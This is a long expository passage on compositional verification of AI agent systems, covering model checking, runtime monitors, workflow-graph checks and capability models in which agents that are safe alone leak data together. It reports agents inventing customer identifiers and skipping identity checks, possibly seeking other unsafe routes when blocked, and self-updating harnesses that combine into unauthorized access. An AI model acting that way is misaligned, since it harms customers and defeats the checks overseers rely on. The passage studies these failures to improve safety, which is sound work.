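# Compositional verification of multi-agent systems: checking single agents, coalitions and the reports that result

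## Agents, joint systems and safety properties

Compositional verification is a family of methods for showing that a system behaves correctly by checking its parts separately and then using those results to reason about the whole. Computer scientists developed these methods for circuits, communication protocols and concurrent programs, which are often too large to check directly as a whole. Groups of agents raise the same difficulty. An agent is any component that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and affects an environment it shares with others. It may be an ordinary program, a controller trained on data, or a language model with tools such as email or a database.

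Arbab, a computer scientist at the Dutch research institute CWI, describes a team of drones that survey a field for disease, drought and flooding. Engineers put separate concerns, such as altitude, battery level and avoiding birds of prey, into separate modules so that they can reuse and verify each module independently. Some requirements apply to a single drone, such as reaching its charging station when its energy runs low. Others apply to the team, such as covering every patch of the field within a bounded time. Even if each drone acts reasonably on the information it has, the drones can still produce an unacceptable result together.

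As a smaller example, suppose a company runs two office agents, a Reader that can open customer records and a Mailer that can send email outside the company. The Reader can pass text to the Mailer, which uses it to determine what to write about. The company's one rule is that customer records must never leave the company.

### Agents as transition systems

The usual mathematical model of an agent is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transitions that each lead from one state to another under some action. One or more states are initial, and every state is labeled with the facts that hold in it. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) gives the standard formal version, the Kripke structure, as a tuple (V, E, I, ℓ), where V is the set of states, E the transitions, I the initial states, and ℓ a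 function from each state to the facts true there. Every state must have at least one outgoing transition, so that the system never gets stuck.

The Reader has two states and the Mailer has three. Each starts in its first state in the table, and the fact "leaked" is true only in the Mailer's "leaked" state.

| Agent | From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | no record open | open | record open |
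| Reader | record open | close | no record open |
| Reader | record open | hand over | record open |
| Mailer | empty | send | empty |
| Mailer | empty | hand over | loaded |
| Mailer | loaded | send | leaked |
| Mailer | leaked | send | leaked |

"Empty" means the Mailer holds no customer record; it can still send ordinary email. Each state in a realistic model of a language-model agent contains far more. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists the state of the task, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls, with labels for facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded".

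When a record is open, the Reader can close it or hand it over, and the table does not specify which. Such open choices, called nondeterminism, are useful for describing language models, whose decisions nobody can predict with certainty. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for groups of agents and then checked the protocols automatically. They wrote each agent decision as an explicit either/or, so the check covers both branches even where a particular model would almost always take the same one.

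The composition of two agents is the joint system formed when they run together. Each joint state pairs one state from each agent and includes the facts of both. A private action changes only its owner's state. "Open" is private to the Reader and "send" to the Mailer. A shared action happens only when both agents can take it, and it changes both their states at once. The only shared action is "hand over". The joint system has 2 × 3 = 6 states and starts with no record open and the Mailer empty.

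This composition lets agents take their private steps one at a time, in no fixed order. Berezin, Campos and Clarke (1998), in *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking*, call it asynchronous, as opposed to synchronous composition, in which every component takes a step at every tick, as in a clocked circuit. Software agents mostly run asynchronously, so testing is weak evidence that a group will work. The group can succeed in every observed run and still stall when two steps occur in an unusual order.

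### Safety and liveness

The company's rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "Every customer who writes in eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the distinction precisely, based on what can be determined from a finite stretch of behaviour. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever.

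- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning such that all continuations of that beginning violate P too.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

Once a record has left the company, nothing later in the run can undo the violation, but a customer still waiting for a reply on day ninety may get one on day ninety-one.

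The drone team's duty to cover every patch within a bounded time is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen. If the deadline passes with a patch unvisited, a finite run is enough to show the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The duty of a drone with low energy to reach its charging station has no deadline, so it is a liveness property.

Many requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. A Mailer that never sends anything obeys the company's rule, so a useful Mailer also has to satisfy a liveness property. Many checks still cover only safety. Xia and colleagues leave liveness out deliberately, because a reviewing agent that may reject drafts indefinitely can be legitimate business logic, and requiring termination would rule out correct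 protocols.

### Reading the formulas

Temporal logic gives such requirements a notation that a program can process. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs, the company's rule is

`G ¬leaked`

The formula `G ¬leaked` means "at every step of every run, no customer record has left the company". G stands for "always" (globally) and ¬ for "not". The other common operators are F for "eventually", X for "in the next step" and U for "until". Dantas and colleagues give `G(tool_call ⇒ X verify_output)`, which requires the step after every tool call to be a check of its output. Because a language-model agent's plan is finite, they use a variant of LTL for finite runs.

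LTL cannot express that something remains possible. CTL, a related logic, adds "for all futures" (A) and "for some future" (E). Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain in *Model Checking* that `AG EF start` means that from every state the system can reach, some future leads back to the start. Logics for coalitions can also express what a chosen group of agents can bring about.

Sometimes "never" is too much to ask and a small probability has to do. PCTL is a version of CTL for that case:

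`P<0.001 [ F<=100 leaked ]`

A safety property can set a limit on a probability, as in "the probability that a record leaks within the first 100 steps is less than one in a thousand". PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, has a notation for such properties, and its *Property specification* pairs several formulas with readings in plain English. With `P=?` in place of the bound, PRISM returns the probability itself. If a model has choices left open as well as probabilities, the bound must hold for every way of settling those choices, according to PRISM's *The P operator*, so the result covers the worst case. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, learns the probabilities from recorded runs, and any errors in those estimates carry over to the result.

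### What a model checker takes in and gives back

A model checker takes in a model and a formula. It gives back either a confirmation that the formula holds in the model or, in most cases where it fails, a counterexample: a concrete run that violates it. For `G ¬leaked` the search is easy to describe:

1. Start from the initial states.
2. Follow every transition out of every state found so far, and keep a list of the states already visited.
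3. If a state with the label "leaked" turns up, stop and print the path that led to it.
4. If no new states turn up, every reachable state is free of the label and the formula holds.

Liveness is harder to check because no finite path can refute it. The standard method translates the negation of the formula into an automaton, runs it alongside the model, and looks for a loop the system could follow forever without the good thing happening.

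Clarke and colleagues, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding model checking, report that some engineers use model checkers only for the counterexamples. In the *TraceFix* experiments, a language model used counterexamples to repair its own protocols. In one recurring fault, a coordinating agent stopped after a fixed number of messages. A failed tool call made another agent send its message again, and the extra message waited for a recipient that had already finished. The checker printed the exact order of steps that led to the fault, and the language model used this to revise the protocol. Of 48 protocols, 30 passed at the first attempt and the other 18 after at most four repairs.

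A confirmation applies to the model, and to the real system only as far as the model is faithful. Sifakis notes that faithful models are fairly easy to generate for hardware and much harder for software. An exhaustive search also covers only the cases within the model's bounds. Xia and colleagues checked each protocol for a fixed number of agents, with limits on its counters and on the number of messages waiting in each channel (three by default). Their checker reports any run that would exceed a channel's limit as a violation, but the guarantee is incomplete outside the model's bounds.

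### State explosion

The running time of the search grows in proportion to the number of states in the model, for LTL and CTL alike. That would be harmless if joint states did not multiply. When n agents have m states each, their composition can have mⁿ states. With 100 states per agent:

| Agents | Joint states | States in separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
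| 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1,000 |

According to Clarke and colleagues, plain enumeration comfortably handles around a million states, which three such agents already produce. Hardware has improved since then, and the checker in *TraceFix* explored 7.7 million states in 45 seconds. But with five agents, the list of visited states alone would fill a terabyte at a hundred bytes per state.

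The figure mⁿ is an upper bound, since many joint states may be unreachable. The protocols in *TraceFix*, which involve three to seven agents, had between 30 and 7.7 million reachable states. The number of agents explains only part of this range. Message channels matter as much, because each one adds more orders in which messages can arrive. A task with five agents and twelve channels can be harder to check than one with seven agents that share only locks.

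Researchers have spent decades increasing the number of states that model checkers can handle. Binary decision diagrams, which store large sets of states in compressed form, raised it past 10²⁰ and later past 10¹²⁰, for systems regular enough to compress well. Partial-order reduction skips redundant orderings of independent steps that end in the same state. Neither technique removes the state explosion problem, which is unavoidable in the worst case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg found 281 models of known size in the benchmark of the Model Checking Contest, an annual competition, and the largest had 10²⁵⁴ states.

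When agents are checked separately, their state counts are added instead of multiplied. Five agents with 100 states each require checking 500 states instead of 10 billion, and when the company installs a new version of the Mailer, only the Mailer needs checking again. Berezin and colleagues called compositional reasoning a necessity for many complex industrial systems. Sifakis was less hopeful a decade later. He expected any fully general theory of it to be intractable and recommended results for particular kinds of property and architecture. They differ over the step from the parts to the whole, which needs a separate argument, often a contract about what each agent may assume about the others.

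### Two meanings of "policy"

"Verifying an agent's policy" can mean two different things. A behaviour policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this sense from reinforcement learning, where the policy π is a function from states to actions. In a language-model agent, the model and its prompt together serve as π. PRISM uses the word in a related sense, for one complete way of resolving the open choices in a PRISM model, also called a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary".

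A permission policy is a set of rules about which actions an agent may take or which tool calls it may make. In *PolicyBank* (2026), the policy is an authorization function that determines which tool calls are allowed in a given state, based on rules written in ordinary prose that the agent has to interpret. *Progent* (2025) uses a formal list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it when their arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify a fallback for a blocked call.

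In a transition system, a permission policy removes transitions, and a behaviour policy selects among those that remain. The Mailer's permission policy might allow email to any address, or only to addresses on an approved list. Its behaviour policy determines which allowed addresses the Mailer emails, and when.

A check that allows every permitted choice covers all the behaviour policies the agent could have, including the one it acquires with its next model update, but some counterexamples will be runs the current agent would never produce. Checking one particular behaviour policy avoids those false alarms, but the result is no longer valid once the model or the prompt changes.

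### The Reader and the Mailer on their own

A search of the Reader alone shows that it satisfies `G ¬leaked`, because neither of its two states is labelled `leaked`. The Mailer has a state with that label, but can reach it only by first taking "hand over", a shared action that needs a partner. Without a partner, the Mailer never leaves "empty", so it also satisfies the property. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, studies the general form of this pattern, in which neither of two agents can reach a forbidden result alone.

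The company now holds two correct verdicts and wants to run both agents together. Several things are still unsettled.

- How much is a pass worth when the agent is a language model and nobody can write down its full table of transitions?
- Does `G ¬leaked` hold in the joint system, and if it fails, what did the separate checks leave out?
- What would the Reader have to guarantee about the text it hands over for the Mailer's pass to remain valid?
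- What could the two bring about as a coalition, whatever the other agents in the company did?
- With thirty agents that learned their behaviour from data, would it be enough to check all 435 pairs?
- If an administrator edits the Mailer's permission policy, how can anyone tell whether the new version allows something the old one forbade?
- What does the person who approves the deployment need to know besides the two passes?

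## Checking one agent on its own

The search that cleared the Reader and the Mailer required a complete table of each agent's transitions. Nobody can write such a table for a language model, which can produce almost any text at any step. For a small learned controller, engineers can distil the neural network into a decision tree and check the tree. For larger agents, they usually check something simpler than the model, such as the program around it, or monitor the agent while it runs. In each case, how much a pass shows about the agent depends on what they checked.

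### Checking choices against beliefs

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) covers rational agents. These are programs that keep explicit lists of beliefs and goals, and plans for what to do when particular beliefs hold. In a robot or a satellite, such a program makes the decisions, and a separate control system runs the motors and reads the sensors.

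Engineers had often modeled both parts together as a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which differential equations govern what happens inside each state. The values a variable can take in one state depend on the values it had on leaving the previous one, so a checker usually has to treat the whole system as a unit. The cost rises steeply as the decisions become more complex. Dennis and colleagues therefore check only the decisions, and they change the property to match:

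`G ¬bad` becomes `G B ¬bad`

B stands for "the agent believes", so the new formula means that at every step the agent believes nothing bad is happening. To check it, the model checker needs a list of the perceptions the agent can receive, but no model of the physics. Wherever the program reads its sensors, the checker tries every combination of those perceptions. It runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine that can back up and take another branch, so nobody has to write a separate model of the program. Running the code is typically much slower than checking a model, and trying every input makes the search larger.

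One of their examples is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid of rubble for a buried person. The checker confirmed that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

`G (B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))`

It also confirmed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. Neither result guarantees that the robot finds anyone. With a broken sensor it could roll over the person, conclude that the area is empty and leave, and both properties would still hold. To get a claim about the world, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

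- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

An automatic logic prover used these assumptions and the verified properties to prove that the robot eventually finds the person. The third assumption is easy to overlook, but the proof fails without it, because a person who moves around can keep missing the robot. The assumption is part of the formula, where people who rely on the result can see it, whereas in a simulated environment it would be somewhere in the simulator's code.

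A second robot in the example lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. The checker could not show that this robot ever believes the person is free, because the sensors might never report it. The checker could show that once the robot believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or already believes they are free.

For the Mailer, the property would be that it never sends text it believes to be a customer record. The Mailer could satisfy this and still send records out of the company every day, if it mistook them for ordinary text. Ruling that out requires assuming that the Mailer recognizes every record it holds. A more basic obstacle is that the checker needs access to the agent's beliefs. A rational agent stores them in a data structure that the checker can read, but a language model has no such list, and what it writes about its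 own beliefs may be wrong.

### Searching the workflow graph

Many language-model agents run inside a framework that fixes the order of their steps. The developer defines a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls, routing decisions and human approvals. The language model runs inside the nodes and influences which edge the agent takes next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts this graph from four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and searches it before deployment.

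Some checks use only the shape of the graph to find exits that no path reaches, steps with no way out, and loops that can never end. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step to an email agent and forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still go out, but normal ones silently stop at the drafting step. A test would reveal this only if somebody happened to try a normal email. The tool reports it at once, with the path that leads to the stuck step.

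Another check, which would suit the Mailer, tests whether every route to the sending step passes through a human reviewer. The tool deletes all the human-approval nodes and searches from the start. If it can still reach the sending step, at least one route bypasses the reviewer. A pass means that every route to the first email includes an approval, but if the workflow then loops back to the sending step, the second email may go out without a new one.

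Rules about the order of events need an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and remembers what it is waiting for. The rule `draft -> F review` means that a review must follow each draft before the next draft begins. Its automaton has three states: idle, waiting and violated. A draft moves it from idle to waiting, a review moves it back, and a second draft while it is waiting moves it to violated. The tool then searches over pairs, each consisting of a node in the workflow and a state of the automaton. Suppose the Mailer's workflow drafts a reply, has it reviewed by a person, sends it and returns to drafting for the next customer, but also contains a shortcut from drafting straight to sending. The search finds this run:

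| Step | Workflow node | Automaton afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | draft | waiting |
| 2 | send, by the shortcut | waiting |
| 3 | draft | violated |

The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, so for a given rule the work grows only linearly with the size of the graph. But the search misses the same shortcut if the workflow handles one customer and stops. The run then ends while the automaton is still waiting for a review, which is not a violation under Xavier and colleagues' definition. "A review eventually follows" is a liveness property. The automaton can check it only if the rule adds "before the next draft", which turns it into a safety property that doesn't catch a missing review after the last draft.

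Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search over pairs finds no violation, no run of the graph reaches one. The search covers every path, including paths the agent would never take, so it will raise some false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many. They also generated ten random runs for each workflow and checked them against the same rules. In one workflow, the exhaustive search found a path with a missing review that none of the ten runs took.

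The evidence that the tool works on real agents is much weaker. Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 test workflows themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each, and deliberately included typical defects. The tool found structural defects in 5 workflows and a missing human approval in 10, though some of those 10 arguably didn't need one. These counts don't show how common such defects are in practice. The tool also handled graphs of 5,000 nodes in about 105 milliseconds, but the graphs were synthetic and the timing covers only the checks on shape, not the automaton.

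A pass also depends on whether the extracted graph is accurate. In LangGraph workflows, the tool identifies a human approval by the word "human" in the node's name, so a node called "manager sign-off" would count as a model call. Worse, a model call named "humanize_text" might count as an approval. The graph also omits what the language model writes, so a workflow can route every email through a reviewer and still send a customer record that the reviewer missed.

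### Letting the model answer anything

When a graph lets a language model choose the next step, a checker can treat the model as an oracle that may return any answer. The input is then a finite-state machine for the surrounding program, with one branch for each answer the program distinguishes. Xia and colleagues did this by writing each agent decision as an explicit either/or. Dantas and colleagues describe a system that applies the idea to a single agent, with separate temporal-logic rules for its memory, tool calls, added skills and required human approvals.

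The appeal is that a pass guarantees the property even if the model is confused or a customer manipulates it with instructions hidden in an email. All the safety therefore has to come from the program around the model. If that program lets the Mailer send anything at any time, the check fails because the oracle may choose to send a loaded record. Suppose instead that the program blocks sending whenever a flag marked "contains record" is set. The check can pass if ordinary code sets the flag each time a record enters the Mailer's memory, but it fails if the language model decides whether to set the flag, because the oracle may leave it unset.

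This makes the method strict, sometimes too strict to be useful. An agent that judges whether a letter is confidential will never pass a check that assumes it could make any judgment. The method can also be too lenient, because the finite-state machine has to merge many real situations into one state. If "send email" is a single action with no address attached, no formula can distinguish a message to a colleague from one to a stranger.

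Tests so far have not settled how well this works for real agents. Dantas and colleagues place the study of the system they describe among the 12 of their 38 with the highest risk of bias, a group marked by early-stage work and thin evaluations in a single domain. Such a system covers all the answers the model could give if it tries every branch of the state machine, but only the answers the model actually gave if it checks the same formulas against recorded runs.

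### Watching the agent while it runs

A runtime monitor doesn't need a complete model. It checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules before the action takes effect, then allows it or intervenes. AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules, and its interventions can block, log or redirect an action. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents in its tests, and brought self-driving systems into full compliance with their rules, with each rule adding milliseconds of delay.

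A monitor checks the real agent, with its actual prompt and inputs, which no check before deployment can do. But its verdict covers only the run so far. By the time a forbidden step comes up, the agent may already have done something that leaves no safe way to finish.

Probabilistic monitors are designed to warn before a violation occurs. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to build a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on each transition. At every step it calculates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state from its current state. Suppose that in the company's recorded runs, an open customer record ends up in the Mailer's memory 5% of the time, and the Mailer then sends it out 40% of the time. The probability of a leak is then 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% once the record is open and 40% once it is in the Mailer's memory. A monitor with a 10% threshold warns only when the record reaches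 the Mailer's memory. With a 1% threshold it warns when the record is opened, which leaves more time to react, but nothing would leak in 98 of every 100 runs that trigger this warning.

Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in tests with household agents, which still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before with stricter thresholds. None of the studies in the survey compares ProbGuard with outright blocking on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether fixed rules would have worked better or worse. An agent given a new model or a new kind of request may also behave in ways that the recorded runs did not capture.

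VeriGuard, a system from Google, generates a policy for the agent, verifies it before deployment, and filters the agent's actions through it at runtime. The verification uses a theorem prover, which establishes a property by logical deduction instead of by search. The language model remains unverified, and the proof covers only what the filter lets through. Of the systems in their survey, Dantas and colleagues consider VeriGuard the closest to a full guarantee for agents that plan as they go, but the policy still has to be finite and fixed in advance.

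A monitor that blocks an agent's actions can enforce only safety properties. Finding out whether the agent still does its job under the monitor takes an experiment.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *The Verifier Tax* with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The models acted as customer-service agents in 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark with written company policies and a simulated database. A task counts as completed if the database ends in the right state, and as safely completed if the agent also broke no policy. Violations include changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's confirmation, and inventing an identifier.

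In the simplest set-up, the model called tools directly. In another, it planned a step, proposed an action and then checked the action against the company's rules. The "verifier" that did this check was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal monitor. If it rejected the action, the model received the reason and could revise. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway so that the conversation could continue.

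| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues report that the verifier stopped as many as 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings under 5% of tasks ended with the right outcome and no violation. The 94% comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Without any verifier, between 0.0% and 2.6% of tasks were safely completed, and adding one left that rate the same or raised it slightly, so blocking did not cause the low rate. The verifier and the planning step together increased computation, multiplying the number of tokens (the units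 of text a model processes) by 2.0 to 2.8.

The verifier intercepted 94% of the bad proposals, but almost no runs were safe, largely because of what it let through. A single violation makes a whole episode unsafe. In retail, an auditing script found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes. In one of them, run without a verifier, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the database accepted the lookup, and the agent completed the task without verifying the customer. The verifier would probably have allowed this too, because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity.

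Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents look for other unsafe routes once the direct one is blocked. That may happen, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, since the agents invented identifiers when nothing was blocking them. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it rests on one study.

The experiment does show that these models recover badly from a rejection. Some episodes went as intended. In one, an airline agent tried to change a reservation before checking the customer's identity, the verifier rejected this, and the agent asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode. But in the airline tasks GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after only 8 of 25 safety rejections. In retail it succeeded after none of three, which is too few to mean much. More attempts would hardly have helped. In 28 episodes the verifier rejected three proposals in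 a row, each time for the same reason, and only one of those episodes succeeded.

Stronger models with a different kind of enforcement did much better. Agent-C, another system in the survey, checks a tool call while the language model is still generating it. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, to steer the model towards a call the rules allow. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. So enforcement need not reduce how much an agent gets done, at least when it supplies a permitted alternative along with the refusal.

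Sah and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for invented identifiers, though they did not test it. Ordinary code would reject any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. Because this decision would no longer depend on the language model, a checker could verify the rule even with the model treated as an oracle.

### Checking the wrong property

Every method so far needs someone to write down the property, and that step can go wrong without warning. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models translate plain-language descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists objects, a starting state and a goal, and a conventional planning program can then find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

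The same task can have many correct translations, so a translation can't be judged by comparing its text with that of a correct one. Zuo and colleagues turned each translation into a graph of objects and facts, added the facts that the goal implies but doesn't state, and tested whether the result had the same structure as the graph of a correct translation. Of the translations GPT-4o produced without extra training, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model in the study, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained for the task, described the right problem in 34.2% of its translations.

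About 70% of GPT-4o's translations were therefore solvable problems that differed from the one described. A planner would return a valid plan for each, and its output would not reveal the mistake. A model checker given the wrong formula behaves the same way. Dantas and colleagues conclude that specification is the bottleneck for the whole field, because a better checker cannot correct a formula that states the wrong property.

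These percentages are for models from 2024, so they don't show how accurate current models are. Many errors came from models adding object types that the planning tasks did not use, probably because similar examples in their training data did. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and a rule such as "customer records must never leave the company" may be easier or harder to translate. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues found that over 90% of translations were well formed, but errors of meaning persisted even with tools that ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements.

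People make such mistakes too. One of the sample rules that Xavier and colleagues provide bears the name "Deploy approval":

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

The formula requires approval after the deployment, although its name suggests that approval comes first. Because of the gap at the end of a run, a workflow that deploys once without approval would pass. A simple precaution is to write down a few runs that should fail and confirm that the checker rejects them. The single run "deploy, stop" would have exposed this problem.

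### What a pass entitles one to say

A verdict on a single agent applies to a particular agent, a particular model of its surroundings and a particular property. The Mailer's pass means that the Mailer, with its three states and four transitions, never reaches a state labeled `leaked` in surroundings where nobody hands it anything.

The result depends mostly on the middle part, the assumption about the surroundings. If the company had followed Dennis and colleagues and let the surroundings supply every possible input, the Mailer would have failed within two steps, since "hand over" followed by "send" leads to "leaked". Whether that failure matters depends on where the Mailer will run. In an office with no access to customer records, it would be a false alarm. But this company plans to run the Mailer next to the Reader, and the check that the Mailer passed did not cover those surroundings.

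## Why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

The joint system of the Reader and the Mailer breaks the company's rule in three steps. The Reader opens a record, the two agents carry out "hand over", and the Mailer sends the record out. Searching each agent separately could not find this run.

In March 2026 Spera published a model that describes failures of this kind with a few definitions. It lists only what each agent can do and what becomes possible when several abilities are present at once, with no states or runs. Spera's main theorem, that safe agents can form an unsafe group, is correct and has a very short proof. Several of the other theorems are wrong, including one that an auditor might rely on.

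### Capabilities, rules and closure

A capability hypergraph consists of a finite set of capabilities and a set of rules. A rule fires when all its preconditions are present, and it then adds all its effects. The structure is called a hypergraph because a rule can start from several nodes at once, while an edge in an ordinary graph leads from one node to another. Some capabilities are forbidden, meaning that no agent or group should ever obtain them.

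Three rules are enough for the company:

1. open records → record text
2. record text + pass text on + take text in → loaded Mailer
3. loaded Mailer + send outside → leak

The Reader starts with "open records" and "pass text on", and the Mailer with "take text in" and "send outside". Only "leak" is forbidden.

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), consists of A itself, the effects of every rule that can fire, and whatever those effects make possible in turn. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's algorithm keeps a counter for each rule of the preconditions still missing.

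1. Put the starting capabilities in a queue.
2. Take one capability from the queue and lower the counter of every rule that has it as a precondition.
3. If a counter reaches zero, the rule fires. Add any effects not seen before to the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

With the capabilities of both agents in the queue, the counters change like this:

| Capability taken | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Added |
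|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| open records | 0 | 3 | 2 | record text |
| pass text on | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| take text in | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| send outside | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| record text | 0 | 0 | 1 | loaded Mailer |
| loaded Mailer | 0 | 0 | 0 | leak |

With only the Reader's capabilities, rule 1 fires but rule 2 does not, because one capability it requires, "take text in", is missing. With only the Mailer's capabilities, no rule fires. Each agent is therefore safe by this definition, but the pair is unsafe.

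The algorithm handles each capability and each precondition once, so its running time is proportional to n + mk, for n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each. It avoids state explosion because agents in this model never lose a capability they have gained. The order in which rules fire therefore doesn't affect the result, and the algorithm has to follow only one order.

### Safe sets with an unsafe union

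Spera proves that two safe sets, A and B, can have an unsafe union. The Reader and the Mailer are one example, but the smallest has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is u₁ + u₂ → f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are safe because cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but their union is unsafe because cl({u₁, u₂}) contains f.

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule has a joint precondition. If every rule had just one precondition, any capability that A and B reached together could be traced back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability belonging to A or B. Then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), so checking each agent separately would be enough. Spera states this only for closures that do not overlap, but the argument also holds when they do. An engineer who can show that no step in a system combines capabilities from two agents can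 therefore check the agents one at a time.

If all the agents pooled together are safe, however, every smaller coalition is safe too. Adding capabilities to a set never removes anything from its closure, so if A is a subset of B, then cl(A) is a subset of cl(B). If one run of the closure algorithm shows that a group of thirty agents is safe, its more than a billion smaller coalitions need no separate check. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves the same one-way implication for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend a language-model agent.

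### Minimal unsafe sets

When the pool is unsafe, the company will want to know which combination of capabilities makes it unsafe. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its capabilities is removed. The four capabilities that the Reader and the Mailer start with form such a set.

Under Spera's coalition criterion, a coalition is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. If a pool is unsafe, we can keep removing capabilities as long as the remainder stays unsafe. Because the pool is finite, this process ends, leaving a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, any pool that contains an unsafe set is itself unsafe, because its closure contains that set's closure.

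To check only one coalition, the company can skip the criterion and run closure on the pool. The minimal unsafe sets are more useful for repairs. To make a coalition safe by taking capabilities away, the company has to remove at least one capability from every minimal unsafe set in the pool. Here there is only one such set, so removing any of its four capabilities is enough.

Suppose the company instead adds an Approver agent, and no email can go out without its approval. Rule 3 becomes "loaded Mailer + send outside + approve → leak", since the Approver might approve anything.

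| Coalition | New capabilities it reaches | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, Mailer | record text, loaded Mailer | yes |
| Reader, Approver | record text | yes |
| Mailer, Approver | none | yes |
| Reader, Mailer, Approver | record text, loaded Mailer, leak | no |

Every pair now passes, but all three agents together fail. The same construction works for any number of agents. If a rule has n preconditions, each held by a different agent, every coalition of n − 1 agents is safe. Checking pairs isn't enough even if every rule has at most two preconditions. With the rules a + b → d and d + c → f, no two of a, b and c are enough to reach f, but all three are.

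Such failures also occur in running software, at least among the parts of a single agent. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools from experience. In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to the group that may see the bank accounts on a list, and another adds an account to the list. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to that account.

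The experiments ran an agent with pairs of updates that were each safe alone and left the agent as useful as before. Together, 43 pairs were unsafe. The rate ranged from 22 of 157 pairs on a set of banking tasks to 19 of 1,243 on a broader benchmark. Some triples were also unsafe even though every single update and every pair in them had passed: 15 of 138 on the banking tasks and 3 of 578 on the broader benchmark. All these results come from one language model, Qwen3-32B, and the rates could be quite different for separate agents that exchange messages.

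### A telecom example that fails by hand

Lists of minimal unsafe sets are easy to get wrong. Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the model to customer service at a telephone company. The system has twelve capabilities, and two are forbidden: changing a customer's payment method and exporting account data in bulk. Three of its six rules matter here (the first has a second effect, which plays no part):

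- classify intent → read billing
- classify intent + look up customer → read payments
- read billing + read payments → bulk export

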